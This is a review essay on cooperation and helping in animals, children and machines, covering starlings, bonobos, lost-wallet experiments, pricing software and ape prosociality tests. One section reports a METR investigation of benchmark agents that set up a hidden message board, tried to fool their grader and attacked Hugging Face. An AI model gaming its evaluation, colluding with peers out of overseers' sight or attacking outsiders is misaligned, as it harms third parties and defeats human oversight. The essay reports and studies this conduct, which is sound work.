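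Earl and colleagues counted a pair of starlings as reciprocating if help had gone both ways at any time during the study, and they did not test whether birds matched the amount. Their result shows that some pairs have strong relationships in both directions, but it doesn't quite show that starlings help because a partner helped them earlier. Two birds that preferred each other's company for some other reason would produce much the same pattern.

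Starlings prefer to help particular non-relatives. Help varied much more from pair to pair than it did when the researchers randomly reassigned it within groups 5,000 times. A bird might also gain from raising anyone's chicks, since starlings in larger groups survive better and have more young, but this doesn't explain why it would prefer some non-relatives to others.

Reciprocity does not easily explain why females that stay in the group they were born in give 55% of their help to non-relatives. None of these females became a breeder there in 152 opportunities, so no one could repay them at a nest of their own. The advantages of a larger group are a more plausible reward. The study measured help in minutes but did not measure how many offspring a helper lost by giving it, so it can't establish that this help is altruistic in the biological sense.

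### Bonobos, dolphins and outsiders

Bats and starlings help members of their own colony or group. *What can we learn from bonobos and bottlenose dolphins* (Samuni, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent evidence that bonobos and Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins give costly help to unrelated members of other groups with no immediate return. Biologists had long thought such help was rare outside our own species.

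The two species have very different evolutionary histories and societies, but both grow up slowly, have flexible social lives and advanced social cognition, and do not defend a range against their neighbours. Samuni and colleagues consider these traits probably fundamental to cooperation across groups. This hypothesis is reasonable, but two species are too few to show which of the traits matter, or whether another shared trait matters more.

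Help that brings "no immediate return" may still be returned later. The starlings took 272 days on average to return help, and bonobos and dolphins live much longer than starlings. Samuni and colleagues list the stability of relationships between groups, and the way animals choose partners in other groups, among the questions for future research. Until someone answers them, it is hard to say whether a bonobo that helps an outsider eventually gets something in return. Either way, other animals also help unrelated outsiders, though people do so on a far larger scale.

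A March 2026 study in *Science Advances* conflicts with bonobos' reputation as the peaceful relatives of chimpanzees, although their help for outsiders fits it well. Researchers spent two to three months at each of several European zoos and recorded every act of aggression, from shouting to physical violence, according to Live Science's *Bonobos are just as aggressive as chimps, but there's a key difference*. Nautilus' *Bonobos May Not Be the Peaceful Apes We Imagined* (2026) reports that the sample included 88 bonobos in 13 groups and 101 chimpanzees in 9.

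The observers recorded 1,368 aggressive acts by bonobos and 1,875 by chimpanzees, about a third of which involved physical contact. After controlling for sex, relationship and context, the researchers found no significant overall difference between the species. The species did differ in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees started most of the conflicts in their groups and attacked both sexes. Female bonobos were as likely as males to start a fight, and they often attacked males.

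These findings don't contradict the review, because the zoo study counted aggression within groups, and animals that fight within their own group can still tolerate neighbouring groups. A count of incidents also gives little information about how severe the worst ones were. Sonya Pashchevskaya, a behavioural ecologist who did not take part in the study, told Live Science that chimpanzees are more prone than bonobos to taking conflict to violent extremes. The bonobo groups also differed from each other more than the chimpanzee groups did, so species is a poor guide to how a particular group behaves.

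### Lost wallets and shared food

Some of the best evidence on how people behave in everyday life comes from a field experiment reported in *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019). Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant gave each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, theatre, museum, post office, hotel, police station or other public building, claimed to have found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left.

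Each wallet was a transparent card case that held a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, a third set held $94.15. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days. They also asked 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists to predict the results for the United States.

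| | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, all 40 countries | 40% | 51% | Not tried |
| Reported, US, UK and Poland | 46% | 61% | 72% |
| The public's average prediction for the US | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| Economists' average prediction for the US | 69% | 69% | 66% |

People were more likely to report a wallet when they had more to gain by keeping it, which neither group predicted. Cohn and colleagues tested several selfish explanations. Security cameras, witnesses and stricter lost-property laws explained little of the difference in reporting rates, so fear of getting caught was probably not the main reason. The wallets that the researchers collected still contained over 98% of the money, so employees were not reporting wallets and keeping the cash. Survey respondents did not expect a bigger reward for returning more money.

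To test for concern about the owner, the researchers removed the key, which is valuable only to its owner, from some of the wallets with $13.45. Leaving the key in raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points, which suggests that some employees cared about the owner's loss. But that concern doesn't explain most of the effect of money, which Cohn and colleagues attribute to people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but the key made no reliable difference to their answers. The researchers acknowledge that answers about an imagined wallet are weaker evidence than behaviour with a real one.

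An employee who returns a wallet to avoid feeling like a thief behaves prosocially, but she is not a psychological altruist, because the owner's good is not what she ultimately wants. Employees in the study also gave up little besides any money in the wallet. They had to write an email, and dealing with lost property may have been part of their job. As Scientific American pointed out, the study did not measure what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street.

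Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, and much of the variation remained after the researchers controlled for national income. Rates were higher in countries with better education, more inclusive political institutions and moral norms that extend beyond one's own group. Differences this large fit the view that people learn much of their helpfulness towards strangers from their society. They might also reflect how much people trust local institutions to work. The effect of money was much more uniform. Money increased reporting in 38 of the 40 countries and did not significantly reduce it in any.

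Food sharing among hunter-gatherers takes place in conditions relatively close to those in which human helping evolved, but it is also hard to interpret. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* describes food sharing as universal among humans and fairly common among other animals, but its causes remain in dispute. Some individuals offer food unprompted, some hand it over when another begs, and some only let others take it. Researchers disagree about whether this last behavior, known as tolerated theft, counts as sharing.

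Suppose a hunter brings home 40 kilograms of meat and his family can eat only 10 before it spoils. He loses little by giving away the other 30. He might do so because his neighbours may feed him when he catches nothing, because guarding the meat is not worth the trouble, or because he wants them to eat. An anthropologist who weighed every portion could not tell which reason he had, since the weights would be the same in each case.

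### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents leave much fuller records than hunters or bats do, including text in which they reason about what to do next. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many had impossible tasks because the specified weakness did not let an attacker in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets have this unintended flaw.

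Some of the agents discovered that they could leave each other messages, and they set up a message board. A few days later, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an outside account in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board.

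About 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of these were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were being tested and were not working for customers, but they attacked a real company.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score by fooling the program that graded them. They expected the program to check how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, and less to steal answers. METR tabulated the motives that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one.

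| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grading program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning help | 21 |

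METR warns that these figures may contain errors. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and assign the reasons, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR's researchers had no time to check the results in detail.

Only about a fifth of these agents cited helping others as a reason to join, but help was common on the board. METR saw agents share discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. It found very few explicit trades and did not notice agents free-riding on each other's work. However, an agent gives up little by posting a discovery, because it still has the discovery afterwards, whereas a bat that regurgitates blood has less left for itself. A general way to fool the grader would also have helped every agent with an impossible task, including the one that found it.

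The experiments in which agents risked their own scores are stronger evidence of altruism. Some agents arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running, too late to use it themselves. In its reasoning, one of them described this as altruistic. Others agreed to tests that would almost certainly make them fail if anything went wrong. One volunteer's transcript ends right after its test, and the other agents warned each other not to repeat the test.

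Many of the volunteers may have given up little, because they were close to the end of their computing budget or believed that the grader would fail them whatever they did. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated to end its run early. After others urged it on, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had come up with the idea of reporting on the grader dropped its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high. The agents apparently took their own success into account and were more willing to help when they had less at stake. People often behave the same way, but so would an agent that gave no weight to its peers and followed their requests whenever it had little to lose by doing so.

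A serious alternative explanation is that the agents were following requests. Agents on the board gave each other assignments, and some pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. METR notes that the agents may have taken such messages as instructions. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, a claim METR did not investigate. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behaviour. Experiments that change the partner, the request or the reward can test these possibilities better than reading transcripts can.

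The agents helped each other but showed little restraint towards everyone else. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack lay outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a human researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. METR searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

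All of the transcripts came from agents that had used the board. They show what agents did once they could communicate, but not what share of the tens of thousands of agents would have joined if they had found the board.

### Petrol stations

Machines can also end up cooperating without exchanging messages. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where automatic pricing software became widely available in 2017. The software sets prices to maximise profit, learning from sales and competitors' prices.

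Stations don't announce buying such software, so the researchers had to infer it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter account by two members of the team, lists four signs: how often a station changes its prices, how fast it reacts to rivals, how strongly it responds to oil prices, and how strongly it responds to local weather. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them around mid-2017.

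Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because its business is already improving. To account for this, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt the software from adoption across its whole brand, reasoning that a brand's headquarters may help pay for it, as brands had done with earlier technologies. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs, by about 15%.

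The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors and stations whose rivals had not adopted it should have benefited too.

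The software's behaviour suggests the same thing. Once all the local stations had adopted it, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with one of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Undercutting rivals then wins a station extra customers only briefly. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in much the same way. This is instrumental cooperation at most, since each program only has to pursue its own station's profit.

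The researchers could not see which program each station used. If local rivals had all bought the same program, its supplier might have coordinated their prices, which would be a different mechanism from programs learning to retaliate. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

### Cooperation against outsiders

Drivers paid for the stations' higher margins, and the agents' teamwork harmed Hugging Face. Both cases fit the definition of parochial cooperation, as do older examples from animals and people. Male chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory together and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. Firms in a cartel agree to keep prices high instead of competing for customers.

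| | Who cooperates | Who pays | What the cooperators stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee border patrol | Members of one group, mostly males | Neighbouring groups | Safety, and possibly land and food |
| Human petrol cartel | Owners of rival stations | Drivers | Higher margins |
| Pricing software | Programs that set prices for rival stations | Drivers | Higher margins |
| Agents on the message board | Mostly copies of one model | Hugging Face | Information about how a program would grade them |

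A cartel gains directly from outsiders' losses, because every extra cent that a driver pays goes to a station. Chimpanzees that take over land also gain what their neighbours lose. The AI agents, however, would have been just as well off if someone had told them how the grading worked, so the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect of getting what they wanted. This made no difference to Hugging Face, but it means the attack suggests that the agents were ready to harm an outsider to reach a goal, rather than that they were hostile towards outsiders.

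Chimpanzees cooperate mainly within their own group, but bonobos, which are just as closely related to us, also help members of other groups. A popular explanation, summarised in Nautilus, is that bonobos had plenty of food and no gorillas to compete with, so males had less need to defend the group. Bonobos and dolphins don't defend ranges, which fits this explanation. If it is right, how a species treats outsiders depends partly on whether they threaten something it needs.

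Group membership was also much looser on the message board than among chimpanzees, which know who belongs to their group, or in cartels, whose members know which firms have signed up. The board was open to any agent that found it, and during the attack newcomers joined in very quickly. But nearly all of them were copies of the same model, so we can't tell from the incident whether they would have welcomed another company's agents, or whether they preferred each other to people. Testing this would require giving an agent the choice of helping a copy, a different model or a human with the same need.

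Such follow-up tests are possible in principle with software. Nobody can rerun a border patrol with different neighbours, and the rules that hold a human cartel together exist mostly in its members' heads, which is one reason competition authorities look for evidence that firms communicated. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could run pricing programs, whose rules are in their code, against simulated competitors and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. METR could not run such tests on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access to it.

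## Helping and sharing experiments with animals and young children

Experimenters can take away the partner, make the help useless or change how much the helper gives up, which they can't do by only observing a bat roost. Over the past twenty years they have done so with apes, monkeys, birds and toddlers, and the results often conflict, even within a single species.

### The prosocial choice test

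In a prosocial choice test, an animal picks between two options that give it the same food, one of which also feeds a partner. Researchers call the options 1/1 and 1/0, with the chooser's reward first. In control trials there is no partner. An animal with an other-regarding preference should choose 1/1 more often when the partner is present. Without the control, a high rate of 1/1 choices would be weak evidence of this preference, because the animal might simply like to see more food on the apparatus.

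In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) tested seven chimpanzees in Louisiana and eleven in Texas, each with partners from its own group. The chooser pulled a handle or a hose to bring food either within its own reach only or, in the 1/1 option, within its partner's reach too. None of the 18 chose the 1/1 option significantly more often when a partner was present. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports a similar result for bonobos.

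| | 1/1 choices with a partner | 1/1 choices without a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees in Louisiana | 58% | 56% |
| Chimpanzees in Texas | 48% | 48% |
| Bonobos | 53% | 49% |

The position of the food affected choices more than the partner did. For example, the odds that a Louisiana chimpanzee chose 1/1 were 95% higher when that option was on the right. An animal that mostly pulls the right-hand handle may not be thinking about its partner's tray.

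Silk and colleagues argue that the chimpanzees understood the apparatus. Choosers could watch their partners eat, and partners sometimes begged. In extra trials in Texas, one option fed only the chooser and the other only the partner, and choosers took their own food over 90% of the time when they responded. But this shows only that the choosers tracked their own food. Opening the door between the cages would have been a better test. A chimpanzee that knew where the second portion went should then choose the 1/1 option and eat both portions.

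The word "indifferent" in the title is also too strong. Given the statistical uncertainty in the Louisiana data, the true rate with a partner present could be anywhere from about 50% to 67%, compared with 56% without one. The experiment can rule out a strong preference for feeding the partner, but not a mild one.

Keith Jensen and colleagues removed the chooser's own reward, which might have distracted the animal. In one of the three experiments in *What's in it for me?* (2006), a chimpanzee could pull a rope to send food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room, and got nothing itself either way. The chimpanzees were neither altruistic nor spiteful, according to the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006). Vonk, Brosnan and colleagues reported another negative result, from two chimpanzee populations, in *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities*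 (2008).

Horner, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees*, got the opposite result using tokens instead of machinery. Seven adult females each chose a coloured token and gave it to an experimenter. One colour earned a piece of banana for the chooser alone, and the other earned a piece each for her and her partner. The researchers wrapped the banana in noisy paper so that the chooser could hear her partner eating. All seven preferred the token that fed both chimpanzees.

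### Why the results conflict

Frans de Waal, one of Horner's co-authors, blames the equipment used in earlier experiments. According to National Geographic, he thinks the levers were too complicated and the chimpanzees often sat too far apart to see how their choices affected each other. He also says they couldn't communicate, though this doesn't fit Silk and colleagues' account of partners who begged.

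Critics have blamed Horner's procedure instead. Tomasello pointed out to The New York Times (2011) that the control sessions came after the test sessions, so the chimpanzees might have tired of the two-portion token by then. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, suggest that the animals had learned to like the sound of food being unwrapped, and note that Horner and colleagues did not check whether the chimpanzees understood the task. Repeating the experiment with food that makes no noise and with control sessions mixed among the test sessions would answer most of these objections.

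Another idea is that chimpanzees help only when asked. *The influence of kin relationship and reciprocal context* attributes this idea to a review of the earlier negative results, and *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request* supports it with experiments in which chimpanzees passed tools mainly to partners that requested them. But according to *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, partners that reached for the food in Vonk and colleagues' experiment were no more likely to get it. EarthSky reports that Horner's chimpanzees gave less to partners that begged persistently or spat water at them, though they were generous to those that gently drew attention to themselves. A request may help a chimpanzee notice that its partner wants something, but does not reliably make it generous.

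Kinship and closeness might matter too. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, mothers and their offspring sat in the same compartment, and one of them chose who would be fed. On average, six chimpanzees chose the option that fed both in 79% of trials. When they could feed only themselves or only the other, they preferred to feed themselves. The 79% is hard to interpret because a chimpanzee sharing a compartment might choose two portions in the hope of getting some of the second.

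The test also makes young children look indifferent. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment that compared chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and people on a similar choice. Five-year-olds did not favour the generous option. Seven-year-olds did, but only when their own reward was the better one, and the chimpanzees behaved much like the seven-year-olds. Only adults were generous in every condition. Tennie and colleagues object that the animals in this series failed the checks of whether they understood the task, so the likeness between chimpanzees and seven-year-olds may be superficial. Whatever the animals understood, children help other people long before the age of five, so failing this test does not show that an individual never cares about others.

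### Targeted helping

In targeted helping experiments, someone is struggling with a problem that the subject can solve. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months in *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006). For example, an adult dropped a clothes peg and reached for it without success, or walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his hands full. In control trials he threw the peg down on purpose, so a child who merely liked fetching pegs would fetch it in both cases. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, usually before the adult asked. Three young human-raised chimpanzees also handed over objects that a caregiver was reaching for, but they did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem.

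Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, repeated the reaching task with chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and an unfamiliar human. *With a Little Help from a Friend*, a commentary on the study, explains that reciprocity is an unlikely motive because the apes barely knew the person and had never depended on them for food or favours. The chimpanzees fetched a stick whether or not they were rewarded, and 18-month-old children did the same. In a second experiment, both groups kept helping even when it took more effort. In a third, a chimpanzee used a newly learned skill to give an unrelated chimpanzee access to food.

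Using a human as the recipient of help is a weakness in the first two experiments. Tennie and colleagues point out that the chimpanzees had handed objects back to their keepers before and had sometimes got food for it. Animals that are rewarded occasionally keep responding long after the rewards stop, so giving no reward during a short experiment doesn't remove the effect of earlier ones. Toddlers have a similar history, since parents thank and praise them for handing things over.

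The third experiment avoids this problem, but a chimpanzee might operate a device out of interest and help its partner by accident. Tennie and colleagues tested this explanation on a group of chimpanzees that had appeared helpful in earlier studies. One chimpanzee, the actor, could release a wooden peg while a partner in another room tried to shake food out of a box. Releasing the peg unlocked the box for six actors and locked it for seven others. Actors that wanted to help should release the peg only if doing so unlocked the box, while actors that just liked the peg would release it either way.

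| Share of trials in which actors released the peg | Releasing it unlocks the box | Releasing it locks the box |
|---|---|---|
| Partner at the box, first trials | 83% | 86% |
| Actor can go to the box itself, before training | 25% | 61% |
| Actor can go to the box itself, after training | 96% | 0% |

At first, actors released the peg just as readily when this shut their partner out, and they lost interest at a similar rate. However, the second row shows that watching their partners hadn't taught them what the peg did, since many locked a box that they could have eaten from themselves. A chimpanzee that doesn't understand a device can't use it to help, so the first trials are weak evidence about motives.

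The trials after training are better evidence because the actors now knew exactly what the peg did. When a partner was at the box, they released the peg even less often than before, and equally rarely whether this would have helped or hindered the partner. Whether the partner was at the box or in an unconnected room also made no difference. The main limitation is the sample size, since only eleven chimpanzees passed the training.

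Tennie and colleagues conclude that earlier signs of helping may have been by-products of the experimental designs. This explanation fits experiments in which the animal either operates a device or does nothing, but it fits less well for the chimpanzees that picked the right tool for a partner's task. Attraction to the tools might explain why they handed one over, but not why they chose the right one. Tennie and colleagues suggest that such chimpanzees were responding to begging or hoped to get food through their partner. Either motive would make the help less kind, but the chimpanzee would still have had to work out what its partner needed.

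### Bonobos

Bonobos might share food even if chimpanzees are too competitive to do so. In *Bonobos share with strangers* (2013), Jingzhi Tan and Brian Hare gave sanctuary bonobos a pile of food and the chance to open a door for another bonobo. They gave up part of the food to let a stranger in. Because they may have wanted the stranger's company, Tan and Hare also ran versions in which the two animals could not meet. The bonobos still helped a stranger get food that they could not reach themselves, but they no longer gave up food they already had.

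Krupenye et al. (2018), in *Bonobos voluntarily hand food to others*, observed bonobos handing over food they already held, which is the most active form of sharing. Discover's *Humans Share Better Than Other Primates, Shedding Light on Our Evolution* reports that the same bonobos refused to share toys and tools, whereas chimpanzees typically share tools but not food. Christopher Krupenye links the food sharing to the bonobos' history of plentiful food, and guesses that they value objects more because they can play or socialise with them.

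These results seem to conflict with the bonobos' failure in the prosocial choice test. The bonobos in the two studies came from different places and faced different tasks, and either difference could explain the conflict. Tennie and colleagues cite another experiment that found helping with tools in orangutans, which spend much of their lives alone, but not in bonobos.

Bonobos can also help by giving information. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (2025), Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye tested three males. One person hid a treat under a cup while a second person either watched or could not see. If the second person then found the treat, the bonobo got to eat it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when the second person had not seen the hiding place. This is good evidence that these three bonobos kept track of what someone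 else knew. It is almost no evidence about their generosity, because a selfish bonobo would have pointed too.

### Marmosets, magpies and parrots

Researchers can use the group service test to check the cooperative breeding hypothesis without separating animals from their group. One animal pulls a handle to bring a board with food on it within the group's reach. That animal can't reach the food itself, and the board rolls back if it lets go, so helping means holding the handle while another eats. In control sessions, the board is empty or a barrier blocks the food, which shows whether animals pull for fun.

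Judith Burkart and colleagues ran the group service test on 24 groups of 15 primate species, including human children, for *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014). How much a species relied on helpers to raise infants was by far the best predictor of how often its members delivered food. The sample is unusually broad, but marmosets and tamarins belong to one family and may owe their similarity to a single ancestor. Azure-winged magpies, a more independent case, also breed cooperatively, and they delivered food to each other in a version of the test for birds. Adult bonobos, whose mothers get much less help with infants, failed both the group service test and the prosocial choice test.

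Kopp and colleagues describe behaviour outside this test that supports the same conclusion. Most primates that hand over food do so when another animal begs, but marmosets and tamarins often call their young and wait with food in the hand or mouth. Adult marmosets offer a youngster more of a food when the youngster has trouble getting it than when it is within easy reach. This looks like sensitivity to need, but it might be a parental habit, which would be weak evidence of how marmosets treat unrelated adults. Tennie and colleagues warn that other researchers' food-sharing experiments have not consistently reproduced these monkeys' generosity, and that the order of tests may have affected some results.

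Grey parrots don't breed cooperatively, yet one of the clearest results on helping comes from them. In *Parrots Voluntarily Help Each Other to Obtain Food Rewards* (2020), Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern taught eight grey parrots to trade metal tokens with a person for nuts. The researchers then gave one parrot tokens but closed its trading window, while its neighbour had an open window and no tokens. Seven of the eight parrots passed tokens to the neighbour from the first trial on. The parrots passed fewer when the neighbour's window was also closed, so they weren't just playing. Six blue-headed macaws in the same test rarely passed any.

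The parrot that passed the tokens could not use them, so it lost nothing by giving them away. The sample was small, and the birds had all learned that tokens are valuable, though so had the macaws. A different task gave weaker results, so parrots, like the apes, can look generous in one experiment and not in another. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, two grey parrots took turns choosing tokens that fed themselves, the partner, both or neither, and only one of them seemed to adjust its choices to its partner's.

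### Sharing after joint work

The interdependence hypothesis predicts that humans will be especially fair when they divide food they obtained together. Katharina Hamann, Felix Warneken and colleagues tested this in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (2011). Two children pulled on the same apparatus to bring rewards within reach, but one ended up with three rewards and the other with one. In other conditions, the children worked side by side on separate tasks or found the rewards without doing any work. Three-year-olds evened out the shares much more often after working together. Chimpanzees let a partner have food equally often whether or not the partner had helped them get it.

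Hamann and colleagues compared each species with itself, so a general difference in generosity or in liking for the reward can't explain why joint work mattered to children and not to chimpanzees. Most comparisons between species lack this advantage. The design can't as easily rule out that the chimpanzees saw the joint task differently. A child who pulls a rope with another child may think of it as "our" work, while a chimpanzee may treat the partner's pulling as a convenient event. However, the interdependence hypothesis predicts that difference.

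In *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023) compared how ten chimpanzees, two bonobos and 48 children return favours. Apes did not exchange food spontaneously. But when they believed that a partner had deliberately given them food, they gave food in return in roughly 75–80% of cases, about as often as young children did. Apes and children differed more when a partner had given nothing, with apes withholding food in response less often. Benozio and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason cooperation is less stable among apes, since a partner that gives nothing is less likely to be refused food. Twelve apes are too few to say much about apes in general. The experiment also does not show whether apes return food out of gratitude or to keep a useful exchange going.

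### Restraint and reassurance

Most helping experiments measure what an animal gives, but an animal might also favor its friends by not taking from them. In *Chimpanzees Steal Less From Their Friends* (*Evolution and Human Behavior*, 2026), Oded Ritov and colleagues studied 26 chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, using long-term social observations to identify pairs of friends and non-friends. One chimpanzee began eating pineapple from a tray, while another in a separate room could pull a rope to take the rest. An inaccessible corridor separated them, so the thief risked little immediate retaliation.

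Chimpanzees stole food in 61% of trials with friends and 70% with non-friends, according to Popular Science's *Chimpanzees steal less pineapple from their friends*. The experiment had 46 pairs with three trials each. If the 138 trials were split evenly between friends and non-friends, the difference is about six thefts. Every thief had pulled the rope in practice trials without a victim, so a chimpanzee that left the tray alone knew how to get the food. Infobae's *¿La amistad como freno?* (2026) adds that friendship still predicted fewer thefts after the researchers accounted for rank. Each victim faced a friend and a non-friend, but these were different thieves, and some chimpanzees may steal more than others regardless of friendship.

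Victims at first reacted more strongly when a friend robbed them, then calmed down over the next trials. Ritov and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees expect better treatment from friends, but they caution that the pattern doesn't show forgiveness. The thief usually took the pineapple, even from a friend, and its motive for sometimes leaving it is also uncertain. It may have cared about its friend's meal or wanted to avoid trouble with a grooming partner later.

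Apes also use friendly touch to prevent conflict over food. Brooker, Goldsborough and colleagues (2026), in *Reassuring body contact promotes social tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees*, watched 116 apes in five groups as they waited for a shared meal. Those that touched each other more in a friendly way beforehand spent more time feeding peacefully side by side. Durham University (2026) reports that the team filmed 60 sessions at sanctuaries in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia, and that the link was strongest in the most tolerant groups. Female bonobos touched other females most, and male chimpanzees touched other males most, though this pattern was clear only in the tolerant groups.

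The experimenters controlled the feeding but not the touching, so a group that was relaxed on a particular day may have both touched more and fought less without one causing the other. Eating next to a neighbour makes sharing and joint work possible, but it is not the same as giving food. An ape that panics or fights over food will look selfish in an experiment even if it has nothing against its partner.

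### Infants and apes as spectators

Infants might prefer helpful characters long before they can help much themselves. In the hill paradigm, an infant watches a shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushes the climber up and another pushes it down. The infant then chooses either the helper or the hinderer. When Kiley Hamlin and colleagues introduced the test in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Many psychologists took this as a sign that children have moral preferences before they learn any moral rules.

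*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a much larger replication by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, did not find the preference. It combined data from 37 laboratories and analysed the choices of 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. About 49% of those who saw the social scene chose the helper, as would be expected by chance. Older infants might still have the preference, or infants might show it in other tests. The replication also does not bear on toddlers' own helping, because Warneken and Tomasello's experiments tested whether 18-month-olds would help someone themselves. But the hill paradigm is no longer good evidence that human babies are born with a preference for helpers.

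Apes have not shown a consistent preference either. Bonobos preferred the hinderer in the hill paradigm, and again when human actors replaced the shapes. One explanation is that pushing another down looks dominant, and bonobos value dominant partners. In *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025) showed the same videos to 12 macaques. The macaques chose the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times, but they looked at the videos only about 40% of the time, so they may have missed what the characters did.

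In *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025) used films of real interactions instead. Four chimpanzees and 16 students watched 200 clips in which one individual groomed, played with, hit or otherwise acted on another. After each clip, they touched one of the two individuals on a screen. Thirty other people had rated how helpful most of the actions were on a six-point scale. For each one-point increase in rated helpfulness, the probability of choosing the individual that acted rose by 2.7 percentage points. Brocard and colleagues found no reliable difference between the species and concluded that humans and chimpanzees perceive helpful acts similarly but respond to them differently.

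Four chimpanzees are too few to establish whether chimpanzees choose the active individual as often as humans do. The estimate is consistent with their choosing it anywhere from 16 percentage points less often than humans to 11 points more often, while the full effect of helpfulness, from the lowest rating to the highest, is only about 14 points. Viewers of both species were also drawn to whichever individual moved more. They chose between the individual that acted and the one it acted on, so they never had to choose between a helper and a hinderer.

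### Differences between humans and other apes

The most consistent difference between chimpanzees and humans is that chimpanzees are more reluctant to give up food. This reluctance appears in experiments with ropes and with touchscreens, and even Tomasello, who thinks that chimpanzees do help, says that they rarely do so when it means giving up their own food. The difference doesn't hold for all other apes, because bonobos sometimes hand food over.

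Krupenye and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about how sharing in humans differs from sharing in other great apes. According to the strong prosociality hypothesis, among great apes, only humans have prosocial motives strong enough to make them hand over food. The bonobos' food sharing is evidence against this. According to the versatile prosociality hypothesis, other apes may hand things over in limited settings, but only humans flexibly share both food and other things. This fits the results better, since bonobos share food but withhold tools, and chimpanzees do the reverse.

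Young children also help in only some situations. They fetch dropped objects at 18 months but may still ignore a partner in a prosocial choice test at five. Work by Alexandra Rosati and colleagues suggests that children share this narrowness with apes. Human adults who help more also tend to share more. In chimpanzees, an individual's tendencies to donate, help and punish are unrelated to one another, and children show the same pattern, according to the Association for Psychological Science. If so, part of the difference between humans and other apes develops during childhood, when teaching and social norms could have considerable influence.

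Equal sharing after joint work appears earlier in children, at around age three. This is the most specific difference between children and chimpanzees, and the interdependence hypothesis predicted it, but far fewer experiments have tested it than have tested whether chimpanzees give food away.

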